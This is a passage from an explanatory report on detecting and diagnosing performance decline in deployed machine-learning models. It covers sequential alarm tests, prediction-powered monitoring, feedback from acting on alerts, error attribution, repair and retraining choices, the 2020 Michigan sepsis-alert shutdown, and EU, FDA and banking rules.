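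0.05 × (0.08/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 1

In a fair game of this kind, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. Staff can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm if it reaches £20. If the error rate is 8% from the start, reaching £20 takes about 400 labels on average.

This simple test assumes that staff know the original error rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas drop that assumption. They calculate an upper limit for the original error rate from a labelled test set and a lower limit for the average error rate since release. The lower limit is valid at every moment at once, because the researchers build it from the same kind of betting argument or from related bounds. The alarm sounds when:

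lower limit since release > upper limit at release + tolerance

The tolerance is the rise in average error rate the operator is willing to ignore. If the model's rate never rises by more than that, the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below a level the operator picks. The guarantee holds even if the error rate drifts over time, provided the operator uses the right type of bound and the cases are independent. Labels can also arrive late or in batches.

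The test tracks only errors, so harmless changes in the inputs don't set it off. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then altered the images in several ways. The test consistently raised an alarm only for images in which the digits had been moved sideways or up and down, although a person would probably find those the easiest to read.

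This protection makes the test less sensitive to small changes. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled test cases, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. With the same margins, if a model had an error rate of 5% at release, the test would raise an alarm only when the lower limit on its later error rate passed 12.5%. A rise to 8% would be very unlikely to trigger it. To detect such a rise, an operator would need a smaller tolerance and a larger test set.

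A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases at a 5% error rate, the gambler typically has about a tenth of a penny left. If the error rate then rises to 8%, the gambler needs more than 1,200 further labels to reach £20. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With a new gambler every week and a target of £1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 weeks.

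*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) aims for the same control of false alarms without any true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues object in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) that such methods need calibration assumptions that are hard to check.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Zhang and colleagues use a second model to label many cases cheaply, then use a few true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

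error rate = error rate on many cases by predicted labels + (error rate on a few cases by true labels − error rate on those same few cases by predicted labels)

Suppose a second model labels 1,500 emails, and the company's model disagrees with it on 10% of them. People and the second model then both label another 100 emails. The company's model is wrong on 12 of these according to the people's labels, but on only nine according to the second model's. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about 3 points, and adding these to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

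On average, this estimate is right even if the second model is poor, because the true labels measure its bias. If the second model is usually right, the correction varies little between samples, and the estimate is more precise than one based on 100 labels alone. If it is often wrong, the correction is noisy, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both terms that use predicted labels by a factor that shrinks towards zero when those labels are unhelpful. They choose the factor using only past data, because choosing it from the current data could bias the estimate.

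They feed these estimates into a sequential test like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The same limit on false alarms holds, however accurate the second model is and whatever kind of shift occurs. But the true labels must come from a random sample of the same current cases as the predicted labels, so the method cannot speed up monitoring of a loan model whose first true outcomes are a year away.

In the experiments, one true label and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. The table shows roughly when each method raised an alarm:

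| Task | Error rate passes the limit | True labels only | True and predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition with growing noise | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Questions to a language model that become harder | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

The extra labels cut the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first task and from 250 to 220 in the second. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm in the image task during the experiment. Alarms came earlier with better labelling models. In the language task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest.

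These gains are useful but modest, and the shifts were artificial. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, much looser than the usual 5%. A stricter limit would delay all the alarms. For a company that already labels a few cases a day, adding predicted labels takes little extra effort, but people still need to label some cases.

### When acting on an alert changes the outcome

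Even complete and prompt outcome data can be misleading if staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients a month, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Another ten patients deteriorate without being flagged. Treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations among the flagged patients who receive it.

| | Silent trial | Staff treat all flagged patients | Staff treat half of them |
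|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured PPV | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 71% |

The model is equally accurate in all three columns. When staff treat every flagged patient, 30 successful alerts a month look like false alarms, and a monitor that compares the results with the silent trial will show a sharp decline. If staff then lose trust in the alerts and ignore half of them, the measured PPV rises from 10% to 25%, even though 15 more patients a month deteriorate. Retraining the model on these records would also lead it to rate patients like those it used to flag as fairly low-risk.

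Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look more accurate. If a bank cuts the credit of customers its model classifies as risky, some may default because of the cut, and the bank will count those predictions as correct.

One remedy is to replace the outcome with clinicians' judgment of whether each patient was already ill when the alert came. The clinicians review a random sample of flagged patients, using only information from before treatment. This works for a condition that is present at the time, such as an infection, but less well for a prediction about the future, because the reviewers have to guess what would have happened.

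Another method is to withhold a small random share of alerts and follow those patients. Because these patients are chosen at random, their outcomes show how accurate the model would be if nobody acted on it. Estimating a positive predictive value of 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 withheld alerts. If the hospital withholds one alert in ten, collecting them would take about nine months. About 37 of the 92 patients would deteriorate, and treatment would have prevented about 28 of those cases.

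Few hospitals could justify withholding alerts for a treatment they know works. The case for doing so is stronger when nobody knows whether the alerts help, since they may also cause unnecessary tests and treatment. A hospital can reduce the harm by withholding alerts only for patients who score just above the threshold, though the results will then apply only to such patients. An ethics committee should approve the plan, including a rule for stopping early. This kind of test is easier to justify when the only loss is money. For example, a bank can let through a random sample of small payments that its model flagged as fraud, and refund any customer who loses money.

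The randomised rollout suggested earlier as a test of whether alerts help patients may be easier to defend. Hospitals still waiting for the alerts can run the model silently, providing outcomes that the alerts have not altered. Patients at these hospitals still go without a possible benefit, so the group should not prolong the rollout just to collect data. Once the last hospital goes live, checks of accuracy will need clinical reviews or withheld alerts.

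## Finding the cause of a decline and choosing a response

A labelled sample can show that a model is making more mistakes, but the right response depends on the cause. If a data feed has broken, for example, retraining would train the model on faulty data.

### The order of diagnosis

Staff should look for causes in roughly this order: a broken pipeline, a change in the case mix, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, a change in the label definition, and a change in how people use the model. The early checks are quick, and a broken pipeline can produce the same symptoms as most of the later causes.

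To check the pipeline, staff can compare the values in the source systems with those the model received for a few dozen recent cases, and look for software changes around the date of the decline. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) describes a sudden fall in the accuracy of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Researchers traced the fall to a switch between two data systems that recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and modified the data input so that the model worked with both. *Shift Happens* (Halamka and Cerrato) reports that an algorithm at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, broke when a vendor's minor software release changed the format of the results.

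If the data are sound, staff should compare error rates within groups of similar cases. If those rates are unchanged but difficult groups make up a larger share of cases, the case mix explains the decline. The model may also be receiving kinds of cases it has never processed. Mayo Clinic tested a vendor's stroke detector on scans from ten known stroke patients, and it identified only one. The clinic uses a quarter of the industry's standard radiation dose, so its scans had a different level of noise from those in the vendor's training data.

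When error rates have risen within groups, the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed. For example, older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions. A model that treats any positive result as a sign of a heart attack will now be wrong more often, even though the field in the record has the same name.

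A changed label definition also raises error rates within groups. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million US adults, which found that the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories changed abruptly by more than 20% when diagnosis codes switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. They also cite a study of new US codes and payment categories for sepsis. After these were introduced, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the recorded death rate fell. To detect such a change, experts can use one written definition to label samples of cases from before and after it. If the model matches the experts' labels equally well in both samples, the label definition has changed and the model is no worse than before.

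The remaining possibility is that staff have changed how they work. In one study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the timing of a laboratory order influenced a model's predictions more than the result did, for up to 86% of tests. If a hospital adds such a test to its routine admission orders, the order is no longer a sign that a doctor is worried, and risk scores may rise for everyone admitted. The model can also alter the records. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk that an algorithm gives a patient a low score because there are few test results, and the score reassures the doctor, who delays further tests. Staff can look for such effects by plotting when doctors order each test, before and after the model's release.

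### Splitting a rise in errors into two parts

Staff can calculate how much of a rise in errors comes from the case mix. If s is each group's share of cases and e is its error rate, the overall error rate is R = Σ s e. The change between period 0 and period 1 is:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ s₁e₁ − Σ s₀e₀

Adding and subtracting Σ s₁e₀, the error rate the new mix would have had at the old rates, gives two parts:

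R₁ − R₀ = Σ (s₁ − s₀)e₀ + Σ s₁(e₁ − e₀)

The first sum is the case-mix part and the second is the error-rate part. Suppose group A shrinks from 80% to 60% of cases and group B grows from 20% to 40%. The error rate stays at 5% in group A but rises from 15% to 25% in group B.

| | Calculation | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% | 7% |
| New mix, old error rates | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% | 9% |
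| After | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% | 13% |

In this order, the mix accounts for 2 points of the 6-point rise and the error rates for 4. An analyst could equally well change the error rates first. The old mix with the new rates also has an overall error rate of 9% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%), so the error rates then account for 2 points and the mix for 4. The results differ because group B's growth and the rise in its error rate together add 2 points that neither would add alone.

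Anyone who reports such a split should therefore state the reference. For choosing a repair, it is more useful to estimate how much each option would reduce today's error rate. Restoring group B's old error rate would lower the total from 13% to 9%. Restoring the old mix of cases would have the same effect, but an organisation can rarely choose its cases.

The split also depends on how the groups are defined. If group B now contains more very old patients, its error rate can rise even though the model does as well as before at every age. Finer groups would reveal this, but each would contain fewer cases.

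### Attribution with many inputs

With dozens of inputs, an analyst cannot make a group for every combination. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead train a domain classifier to tell old cases from new ones. They use its probabilities to give more weight to cases that are common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of input x, its weight in this shared mix is proportional to:

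p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the example above, the shared mix is 72% group A and 28% group B. The method then splits the rise in errors into three parts:

| Step | Overall error rate | Part of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix to shared mix, at old error rates | 7% to 7.8% | 0.8 points: more of the difficult cases already common in training |
| Old error rates to new ones, on the shared mix | 7.8% to 10.6% | 2.8 points: changed relation |
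| Shared mix to new mix, at new error rates | 10.6% to 13% | 2.4 points: cases that were scarce in training |

The case mix now accounts for 3.2 points in total, which differs from both earlier answers. The shared mix has the advantage of comparing error rates only on kinds of cases that appear in both periods, because a completely new kind has no old error rate to compare.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census data to predict whether someone has a job. The last column shows accuracy on the target population before and after the remedy.

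| Problem | Main cause the method found | Remedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | Changed relation | Add education as an input | 61% to 70% |
| Trained only on people aged 25 or under | Unfamiliar cases | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under | More of the difficult, familiar cases | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

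The third remedy needed no new training data, so distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar cases could spare an organisation from running a survey. However, the researchers had created these problems themselves and knew what the method should find. In the first case, the method could show only that the relation had changed, and someone who knew the two states would still have had to think of education. The method also requires true outcomes for some new cases, though fewer than training a new model would.

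Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with the choice of reference by averaging. They calculate how much performance changes as the parts of the data shift one at a time, in every possible order, and give each part its average contribution, called its Shapley value. In the two-group example, this assigns 3 points to the mix and 3 to the error rates.

Their method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and true outcomes from both periods. Zhang and colleagues show why the diagram matters with two hypothetical processes. In one, the input causes the outcome and the average input shifts. In the other, the outcome causes the input and the average outcome shifts. The same model's performance changes by the same amount in both, so the size of the change is not enough to identify the cause.

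### Estimating what a repair would gain

Several faults may occur at once, and the most obvious may not be the most harmful. Leest and colleagues propose testing each repair on older cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose age is missing from 60% of this week's customer records. The analyst deletes age from 60% of the older records and fills the gaps in the same way as the live system, then weights the records so that unaffected inputs, such as country, match this week's customers. The model's score on the altered records estimates its current performance. Scoring it again with the ages restored shows roughly how much the repair would improve performance.

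They illustrated this by adding five faults to the music streaming data over 12 weeks. In week 6, the step that adds customers' profiles was failing for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the currency units was the best repair, but it appeared slightly harmful in a test that ignored changes in the customers. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the customers who left.

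Across 15 datasets, the method generally estimated repair gains better when it accounted for changes in the population. But it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8 of the streaming example, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. All the faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that staff had already identified them. The method is therefore more useful for ranking known faults than for finding unknown ones, and nobody has yet shown how well it works in a live system.

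### Matching the response to the cause

If a data feed has broken, the organisation only needs to repair it and rescore any cases that staff have not yet acted on. If the label definition has changed, the organisation has to decide which definition it needs for its decisions and relabel cases to match. If staff have begun to ignore alerts or trust them too much, staff training or a different alert may help more than a new model.

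Moving the threshold is suitable when the model still ranks cases well but raises too many or too few alerts. As in the silent trials, a higher threshold means fewer alerts but more missed cases.

Recalibration converts the model's scores into new probabilities while keeping the cases in the same order. It suits a model that still ranks patients correctly but overstates everyone's risk, as can happen when a new treatment becomes common. If 6% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% now fall ill, the software can show 6% for that score. Recalibration requires data on far fewer outcomes than retraining does. But neither recalibration nor a new threshold can help if the model has become worse at ranking similar cases.

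Retraining is the natural response to a lasting change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, if there are enough sound labels from after the change. If the errors are concentrated in a recognisable group, staff can stop using the model for that group. For example, Mayo Clinic's stroke detector might still work on standard-dose scans. While staff look for the cause, they can use a simpler method, such as a checklist or last year's average, after checking that it doesn't depend on the same broken input.

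Withdrawing a model is right when it may be doing harm and nothing safer is ready. Staff can narrow a model's scope or switch it off within hours, so they can act before they know the cause and restore it if the problem turns out to be small.

### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining on faulty data can replace a temporary problem with a lasting one. Suppose a fault makes a streaming service record zero activity for half its users. A model retrained on this data will learn that zero activity is only a weak sign that someone will leave. After engineers repair the fault, the model will underestimate the risk for people who really have stopped listening. Retraining on records from a temporary event, or on outcomes that staff changed by acting on alerts, causes similar problems.

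A change in how labels are assigned can also be misleading. If a hospital had retrained its model on the new codes after the change in sepsis coding, the model would have predicted more sepsis and agreed better with the records, but it would have been no better at finding ill patients.

Using only the newest records also has a drawback. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) describes a weather experiment that trained the same kind of neural network on either a year or three months of data. The three-month version's errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. A longer record covers more conditions but includes more outdated cases, so a developer should test several lengths.

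Methods for adapting a model to new data can also fail. Cai and colleagues examined one that trains a network on satellite images so that its internal features are similar for old and new images. The method reduced the accuracy lost to changes in those features, but the relation between the features and the correct answer became less stable. Overall, the adapted network did no better on the new images than an ordinary one.

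Before replacing a model, staff should compare the old and new versions on recent labelled cases that neither was trained on, and repeat the earlier stress tests. They can then run the new version for a time without acting on its outputs. They should keep the old version ready in case they need to return to it.

### The study behind the 91% figure

Some developers retrain on a fixed schedule because they expect every model to decline. Vela and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and reported that performance declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations, which seems to support that expectation. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date, and divided its squared error on that date by its squared error at the time of training. They ran 20,000 such simulations.

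The figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not state how much the error had to rise, or for how long, to count as a decline. A model can also remain useful after a large relative rise in error. If a model starts with an R² of 0.9, its mean squared error is 10% of the outcome's variance. Doubling that error lowers R² to 0.8 if the variance stays the same. The same doubling would lower R² from 0.7 to 0.4.

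The 128 combinations are also weaker evidence than 128 independent tests would be, because many of the datasets are related. Fifteen cover flight delays at US airports, which have storms and airlines in common, and 11 cover share prices, which often move together. Four others come from hospitals and two cover the weather in Basel. Share prices are also an unusually hard test, because they can rise well beyond their range in the training year. A random forest, one of the four types of model, averages past outcomes, so it cannot predict a price higher than any it trained on.

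Vela and colleagues argue that this "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon that changes in the data cannot fully explain. They chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, but the relation between inputs and outcome could still have changed gradually. A fixed model's expected error changes only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, however old the model is.

Their results do show that models can differ greatly in how well they withstand the same change. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model remained accurate, so it is worth testing candidate models on data from later periods before choosing one. But 91% is not the probability that a particular hospital's or bank's model will decline, and the study did not test whether scheduled retraining would have helped.

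A change in performance over a longer period can be easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care data from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. A hospital can weigh those numbers against the cost of an update, which it cannot do with a ratio of squared errors.

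### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

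| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fourth rows, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were missing. Even if none of those patients had set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to about 14% (953 of 6,634). Their absence could not have raised the total number of alerts, so the patients who remained or arrived must have set off at least 410 more a day.

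The counts don't show whether those alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter co-written by Karandeep Singh, the chair of Michigan's clinical AI committee, calls them spurious and says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. But Wong and colleagues, including Singh, did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that patients were more severely ill on average, so many alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections.

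The committee had to decide without this information. Each alternative to switching the alerts off would have required something specific:

| Response | What Michigan would have needed in April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Repair the feed | A fault to repair. A rise at many hospitals at once makes a local fault unlikely |
| Move the threshold | Stored scores to find a level with fewer alerts, and recent outcomes to estimate how many sepsis cases it would miss |
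| Recalibrate | Outcomes for recent patients, with and without COVID-19. The ranking would have stayed the same |
| Retrain | Many labelled sepsis cases among COVID-19 patients, an agreed definition of sepsis for them, and time for a new silent trial |
| Narrow the scope | Prompt COVID-19 test results, and evidence that the alerts still worked for other patients |
| Fall back to a simpler method | A checklist that could tell sepsis from COVID-19. Common ones use fever and fast breathing, which occur in both |

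A higher threshold was probably the most practical alternative. Returning to the earlier number of alerts across the 24 hospitals would have meant removing 410 of the 1,363 alerts, or about 30%. Staff could have used stored scores to find the threshold that would do this within a day, but not to find how many sepsis patients it would miss.

Switching the alerts off required only the authority to do so and a way to tell staff. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), Singh says that nurses had described the number of alerts as untenable. The decision was reasonable, because there was only weak evidence that the alerts helped patients even in normal times. Some patients may have received treatment later without an alert, but neither the letter nor the study reports how many. A hospital in this position can keep the model running without alerts and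 compare its scores with later diagnoses to decide whether to switch the alerts back on.

### Legal duties

The law may also require an organisation to monitor a model, and may restrict the changes it can make. The EU AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for gaps and possible biases, and to use data that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and setting. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it too. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

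These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers seek approval in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and then make the approved changes without a new application. FDA guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that these plans describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer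 will test them and what risks they carry. Some software that supports doctors' decisions does not count as a device, so these rules do not cover every hospital model.

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a gradual loss of accuracy may not lead to an event that anyone recognises as reportable. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, though the request created no new duties.

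The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the main principles for US banks in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They asked banks to have people with some independence from the developers validate each model, to keep monitoring it, and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance covered models bought from vendors as well as those built in-house. Such guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners use it to judge how well a bank manages its risks. Regulators can revise or replace it, so a bank should confirm which version is current and whether it covers the type of model being used.
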